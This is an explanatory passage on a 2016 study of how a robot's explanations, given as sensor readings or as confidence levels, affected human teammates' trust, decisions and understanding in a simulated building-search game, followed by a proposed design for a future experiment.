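*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) compared explanations based on a robot's belief with explanations based on its observations. The researchers wrote the robot's probabilities by hand instead of having it learn a world model, and the robot calculated its belief with the usual update rule.

In an online game, the robot scanned buildings for danger and told a human teammate whether each one was safe. The teammate decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to start again. One version of the robot had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, although its microphone might still pick up a suspicious conversation.

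After giving its verdict, the robot either added nothing, reported how confident it was ("I am 78% confident about this assessment") or reported what its sensors had found. An extended account, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), includes another version that left out the microphone. The results for the faulty robot were:

| What the robot added to its verdict | Missions completed | Correct decisions | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) |
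|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.2% | 71.9% | 3.66 |
| Two sensor readings | 43.0% | 74.0% | 4.46 |
| Three sensor readings | 93.7% | 87.0% | 5.71 |
| Its confidence | 97.0% | 91.9% | 5.51 |

Giving people either three sensor readings or a confidence level helped a great deal, and the study found no significant difference between the two. But with only 18 and 19 people in these groups, it could reliably have detected only a large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The gap between these groups and the group given no explanation is much larger. However, the extended account says the useful explanations were added in a second round of recruitment, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the rounds. When the robot made no mistakes, explanations had no significant effect.

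Showing people two sensor readings didn't help them complete missions, probably because the readings left out the microphone, the only source that could warn of a gunman the camera had missed. This fits the corridor example, where an observer needs all the readings to reproduce a sound agent's belief. People can easily combine three readings in their heads but not thousands of camera images, so a summary of the agent's belief should be more useful for an agent that learns from images, though this study didn't test that.

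People who were told only how confident the robot was still felt they understood how it made decisions. Wang and colleagues found this concerning, because a confidence percentage doesn't show how the robot works. A teammate can use the percentage to decide when to be careful, but a repair crew can't learn from it that the camera is broken. Explanations that give the robot's belief without the evidence behind it may be enough for an operator but not for a developer.

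No published study appears to have compared explanations from a trained world model's latent features with explanations from observed features. A fair comparison would use the same agent for both groups of participants and give the observation group the agent's recent history as well as its current view. It should include episodes in which the agent's belief is wrong, since latent features have the clearest advantage there. Participants would predict what the agent will do after a change they haven't seen, and the researchers would score those predictions separately from how well participants felt they understood the agent.
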